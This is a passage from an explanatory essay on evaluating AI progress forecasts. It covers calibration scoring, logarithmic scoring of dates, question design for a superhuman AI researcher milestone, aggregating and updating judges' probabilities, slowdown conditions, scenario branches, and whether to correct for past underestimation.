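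*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined three real studies, covering political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil markets and growth. It estimated that their 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Less information was lost than in the example, partly because the method records only which part of an expert's range each answer fell into, which hides some of the shared error. Still, in simulations, a standard test that ignores the links between questions rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%, because it counted one shared surprise against them many times.

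Choosing more varied questions increases the number that are effectively independent. If the 20 questions come in five unrelated groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 only within each group, they count as 10.5 independent questions. But variety also reduces relevance somewhat, because a question about chip exports is a weaker test of someone's ability to forecast automated research than one about coding agents.

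Finding out which of two forecasters is better takes fewer questions than finding out whether either is calibrated. *ForecastBench* (2024) explains that when both answer the same questions, unexpected outcomes affect both scores, so a small but steady advantage shows up clearly. It also notes that its tests treat questions as independent, which may overstate the certainty of the rankings.

### Scoring a forecast of a date

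The Brier score suits a yes-or-no question, but many AI forecasts spread probability over years. The logarithmic score handles these:

score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

A lower score is better. If the event has not happened by the day of scoring, the score uses all the probability the forecaster placed after that day. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives this version from the ordinary score.

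For example, in the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues for an Automated Coder (AC), Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was January 2027 and his median was November 2027. Lifland's were June 2027 and January 2030. If we spread the 40% probability between each pair of dates evenly, that is 4% per month for Kokotajlo and about 1.3% per month for Lifland.

| What has happened | Kokotajlo's score | Lifland's score |
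|---|---|---|
| AC arrives in September 2027 | −ln 0.04 = 3.2 | −ln 0.013 = 4.3 |
| No AC by November 2027 | −ln 0.50 = 0.7 | −ln 0.84 = 0.2 |

Only the gap between two scores matters, because measuring in weeks instead of months would raise both figures in the first row equally. The gap also determines how far to shift trust from one forecaster to the other. Someone who initially trusted both equally should put about 76% on Kokotajlo's forecast after an arrival in September 2027, or about 63% on Lifland's if there had been no arrival by November.

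A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they really believe. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 product failures and five forecasters. The logarithmic score gave first place to the forecaster who used the most information correctly. A simpler rule, which rewards forecasters in direct proportion to the probability density they gave the actual date, gave first place to one who had the same information but consistently predicted failures too early. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the logarithmic score remains proper for events that have not happened yet, and shows that several common alternatives do not.

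Taggart and colleagues also prove that no such rule exists for an average date, because the average depends on how late the latest dates are, which is unknown at the time of scoring. A forecaster who wants a forecast scored before 2030 should therefore publish a median and a range.

A deliberate slowdown also makes forecasts harder to score fairly. The proof by Jonkers and colleagues for varying cut-off dates assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to how close the event was. That assumption fails if governments step in because a SAR is months away. Stopping the clock on the day the slowdown begins, and scoring the forecasts as if the event were still to come, will then penalise the forecasters who expected a SAR soon.

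### Fixing the question

The rest of the method is easiest to follow with one example, "SAR before 2028, absent a deliberate slowdown". The claim needs a rule that strangers could apply:

- **Event:** by 31 December 2027, at least one AI company has automated researchers that it would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Judges:** five outside assessors, named in advance, examine the companies' internal systems. At least three must agree, by 30 June 2028, that the event happened in time.
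- **Condition:** the question is void if, before the event, a government order or a public agreement stops any of the three leading companies from training or using its best models for 90 days or more.
- **Access:** the question is also void if the companies don't let the assessors in.

The last line matters because, if a lack of access counted as "no", a forecaster who was sure that a SAR would exist but expected it to be kept secret would have to give a low probability. Readers would mistake that for doubt about AI capability.

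People can understand even a carefully worded question differently. For a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR wanted to ask whether AI progress would become three times as fast. It settled on asking whether some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018. Under the question's terms, a hypothetical panel of experts would compare models too different for any single benchmark. METR still found signs that participants had understood the question differently.

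### A starting probability

The example uses METR's estimate for Anthropic as new evidence. The starting probability has to come from what people knew before the estimate, so that it isn't counted twice. The example therefore begins on 1 September 2026, 16 months before the deadline.

A first estimate can come from a reference class of past technology forecasts. About 40% of those with horizons of up to ten years came true close to the predicted date. The success rate was 48% for Benaich's yearly AI predictions, and only one in five for the high-profile claims in the AI Forecast Ledger, which has five of them. A SAR would be more novel than most of the technologies in the first class, so 40% is probably too high.

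A trend model gives another. In August, Kokotajlo gave a SAR a 50% chance before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues, which means a median wait of 28 months from the start of September. Suppose the wait follows a lognormal distribution. The chance of a SAR within 16 months then depends on the spread, σ:

| Spread (σ) | Two-in-three range for the wait | Chance of a SAR before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
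| 0.4 | 19 to 42 months | 8% |
| 0.8 | 13 to 62 months | 24% |
| 1.0 | 10 to 76 months | 29% |

Past errors help to choose between these rows. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later. The old model had given Lifland a date of December 2028 for a similar milestone, which was then three years away, so the wait at least doubled. The project's April revision then cut Kokotajlo's remaining wait for an Automated Coder by more than a third. A doubling of the wait would be quite rare if σ were 0.4, but an ordinary error if it were 0.8. Kokotajlo's August range for an Automated Coder implies a σ of about 0.85, so 0.8 is not excessive. With that σ, the trend gives 24%.

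Widening the range raised the probability here from 8% to 24% because the median lies after the deadline, and a wider distribution puts more of the probability before it. If the median wait were 10 months, the same widening would lower the probability from 88% to 72%. Allowing for past error moves a forecast towards 50% from either side, which differs from moving every date later. Halstead's adjustment to the August model was of this kind.

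### Combining models and judges

Suppose a reader now has five estimates from before METR's report: 40% from the reference class, 24% from the trend, 50% from another modeller, 30% from an AI forecasting system and 10% from a superforecaster. (The last three are invented.) The median is 30%.

The alternative is to average the log-odds. Odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Taking the natural logarithm of each judge's odds, averaging, and converting back to a probability gives 28%. The two methods agree because the five estimates aren't far apart.

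The median and the log-odds average give different answers when one forecaster is extremely confident. If the superforecaster said 0.1% instead of 10%, the median would still be 30%, but the log-odds average would fall to 13%. That drop is right if the superforecaster knows something decisive, such as that no company has the chips it would need, but wrong if the superforecaster was careless about the difference between 0.1% and 1%, as most people are. Few people can defend very small probabilities for AI events after the results of the past five years, so the median is the safer default. Log-odds averaging is better for a group whose extreme forecasts have proved reliable.

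Judges, like questions, provide overlapping information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth fewer independent ones, often remarkably few. By the formula for questions, the five judges are worth 1.7 independent judges if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and a hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth less than two.

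Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine forecasts from experts who have seen some of the same evidence. Suppose two people both started at 20% and moved to 40%. If they read different evidence, someone who knows what both of them know should be at 64%. If they read the same METR report, the combined forecast should stay at 40%. So it helps to ask each forecaster what changed their mind before combining their forecasts.

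### Updating on new evidence

The median of 30% is the probability before METR's report on Anthropic. Bayes' rule adjusts it by comparing how likely such a report would be in two cases:

new probability = (0.3 × a) / (0.3 × a + 0.7 × b)

Here a is the chance of seeing the report if a SAR will arrive before 2028, and b is the chance of seeing it if one won't. Both are judgements, and the values below are only illustrative.

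A reader who finds the report convincing might set a at 0.5 and b at 0.1, which gives a new probability of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07) = 68%. Another reader might notice that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence and that AI can speed up researchers for years without replacing them, and so set a at 0.4 and b at 0.2. The new probability is then 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.14) = 46%.

Only the ratio of a to b matters. Starting from 30%, a SAR becomes more likely than not if the report was more than about 2.3 times as likely in a world where one is coming as in a world where one isn't. Lifland and colleagues call a SAR in 2027 likely, while Mowshowitz puts it somewhat below 50%. Their disagreement may be almost entirely about whether the ratio is above 2.3.

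Evidence against a SAR should be treated the same way. METR's staff judged none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful. If that result had a 50% chance of occurring with a SAR on the way and a 70% chance without one, it would lower an estimate of 68% to 60%, and one of 46% to 38%. Reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them much faster should add little, because METR had already interviewed employees and seen the company's data. The rest of this example uses the 46% estimate, which allows for the weaknesses of METR's evidence.

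### Removing the condition

The 46% holds only if no slowdown comes first, so the reader now needs the chance of a slowdown.

The closest published forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. This is a rough proxy because a company barred from releasing a model can still use it internally. The forecast also covers only first releases. Two days after the survey closed, the American government forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, but this did not count because they were already on the market.

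Suppose the chance of a slowdown before a SAR and before 2028 is 20%, and a SAR would still arrive in time in 15% of those cases, perhaps at a company that the slowdown did not cover. The overall probability is

0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.40.

Starting from 68% instead, it would be 57%.

"If no slowdown happens" and "if nobody were to slow AI down" sound alike, but a projection can have a different probability under each, because governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing fast. For example, there could be two equally likely worlds. In the fast one, a SAR will arrive in 2027 unless somebody slows AI down, which has a 40% chance of happening. In the slow one, no SAR is coming and the chance of a slowdown is 5%.

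If nobody ever intervened, the chance of a SAR would be 50%. Among cases with no slowdown, however, the chance is 0.30 / 0.775 = 39%, because a lack of government intervention is evidence of the slow world. Multiplying this 39% by the 77.5% chance of no slowdown gives the correct overall chance of 30%. Using 50% instead would give 39%, which is too high.

The example's question becomes void after a slowdown, so its 46% is a probability of the first kind. In their August forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so their probabilities are of the second kind. To convert these into overall probabilities, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is in the worlds where AI would otherwise advance quickly.

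### Turning scenarios into branches

A writer of scenarios can make them scorable by defining branches that cannot overlap and that together cover everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave *AI 2027* two endings, a race and a slowdown, but these leave out the possibility that AI never gets far enough for either. With the numbers from the worked example, a complete set for the end of 2027 would be:

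| Branch | Probability | Logarithmic score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A SAR arrives with no slowdown before it | 37% | 1.0 |
| A slowdown comes first | 20% | 1.6 |
| Neither happens before 2028 | 43% | 0.8 |

Someone who gave each branch a probability of one third would score 1.1 whatever happened. Each branch can still have a full story, which readers can enjoy or dispute without confusing its details with the branch's probability.

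Early indicators let people check the branches before the end. Suppose the indicator is that by 30 June 2027 an outside body estimates that AI has sped up progress at a second leading company by at least 1.5 times. The writer gives this an 80% chance in the first branch, 60% in the second and 30% in the third. (These figures are invented.) Weighted by the branches, the chance of the indicator is

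0.37 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.3 = 54.5%.

That is itself a forecast, which readers can score in July. The branch probabilities change to 54%, 22% and 24% if the indicator appears, and to 16%, 18% and 66% if it doesn't. Publishing these figures now would make it harder for the writer to explain away a disappointing result. Planning triggers need the same kind of date and wording, though officials decide separately what to do when one is met.

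### Forecasts made within scenarios

In several studies, researchers have asked people how likely an outcome is overall and how likely it is assuming a particular scenario happens. Comparing the answers can show whether two groups disagree about how likely the scenario is or about what would follow from it.

In the METR pilot, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the probability of the threefold acceleration before 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so that result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups. A high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks last a day, would have changed the forecasts little because many participants already expected it.

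The groups still disagreed widely about how an acceleration would affect society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The median superforecaster gave each event a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap, so more evidence about AI research would not settle this disagreement.

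Forecasts that assume a scenario can also be checked for consistency with the overall forecast. Suppose one superforecaster had given both median figures, 8% overall and 18% assuming the month-long result. The 8% would have to be at least 18% times the chance of that result, so the chance could be no higher than 44%, and a forecaster who put it at 70% would be contradicting themselves. The check is only approximate for group medians, and METR warns that some of the averages are fragile because there were so few participants.

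In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents didn't have to guess how a panel would vote, which avoids the confusion over LEAP's 23%. On average, economists gave a combined probability of 61% to moderate or rapid progress.

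The median forecast for annual American economic growth was 2.5% in every group. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. About half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do, and less because they differed on how soon it would come. For a finance ministry, a better date for the SAR may be less useful than a better account of what happens to wages and jobs afterwards.

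In LEAP's ninth wave, held in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance, in slow and rapid AI progress scenarios, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. By 2030, the chances were 0.08% and 1%, a twelvefold difference, though people are poor at judging such small probabilities.

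The same survey includes a forecast that anyone can soon check, for the losses Americans report from cybercrime. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. Losses had doubled in three years, and that trend alone would bring them to about $27 billion, between the two forecasts, so the 2026 figure will probably do little to show which scenario is under way. The forecasts for 2031 are further apart, at $46 billion and $70 billion, so that year's figure would be more informative, but it will come much later.

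All these studies are limited because only one scenario will happen, so forecasts made within the others can never be scored. If progress is slow, nobody will learn whether the economists were right about rapid progress. Repeating such surveys with scenarios for the next six or twelve months would at least build up a record of scored forecasts, since different scenarios would come true at different times.

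### Whether to correct for past underestimation

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so one might raise every new forecast to compensate. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 AI Digest survey can help test that adjustment, because the survey came after the large misses of 2021 and 2022. For example, one could add 25% to the progress that the median respondent expected on each benchmark and check whether the forecasts become more accurate.

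| Benchmark | Median forecast | With 25% more progress | Result | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.23 | 1.13 | Original |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% | Original |
| Cybench | 62% | 69% | 82% | Corrected |
| OSWorld | 60% | 69% | 72.6% | Corrected |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 50% | 40.7% | Original |

The correction makes the forecasts more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on three. On the four that use percentages, the average error is about 10 points with or without it. A 25% correction is also mild compared with the miss on the MATH benchmark, where progress in the year to June 2022 was more than seven times what forecasters expected. A correction that large would have produced forecasts far above 100%.

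The test can't settle the matter, because it had only five questions and they were linked. The respondents were also more enthusiastic about AI than a general panel, and LEAP's members, who made their forecasts later, still forecast much too low on FrontierMath. Still, the test suggests that a correction has to fit both the forecaster and the question.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events have moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, so speeding up the scenario would have made it less accurate. But even this fast scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Todd points out that it put the rate at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

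A correction also adds error when the forecaster has already made it. Todd, for example, has already fixed the mistakes that made the early forecasts too slow, so correcting for them again would overshoot. In the worked example, METR's estimate showed unexpectedly fast progress, which already raised the probability from 30% to 46%. Raising it again because people tend to underestimate AI would count much of the same surprise twice.

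A correction belongs in the individual estimates that have a known bias, before they are combined. For example, a reader might double the superforecaster's 10% because that group's benchmark forecasts have been too low. This would leave the median of the five estimates at 30% and raise their log-odds average from 28% to 32%.

### Checking someone else's projection

A reader can apply most of this to a published projection in a few minutes:

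- **Look for a definition and a rule for settling it.** If there is none, write one and estimate that instead, as Redwood Research did with Anthropic's "powerful AI".
- **Find out what kind of date it is.** A modal year, a median and a company's target can be years apart.
- **Find the condition.** Check whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down, and whether it means "if no slowdown happens" or "if nobody were to try".
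- **Compare the range with past revisions.** If the forecaster's median has moved by two years in twelve months, a range of one year is too narrow.
- **Trace the evidence.** Three forecasts that rest on the same METR report are closer to one forecast than to three.
- **Count the record properly.** Ask how many separate surprises the forecaster's hits and misses represent, and who graded them.
- **Ask what would change the forecaster's mind by next summer.** If nothing that could happen by then would lower the probability, nothing that happens by then should raise it either.
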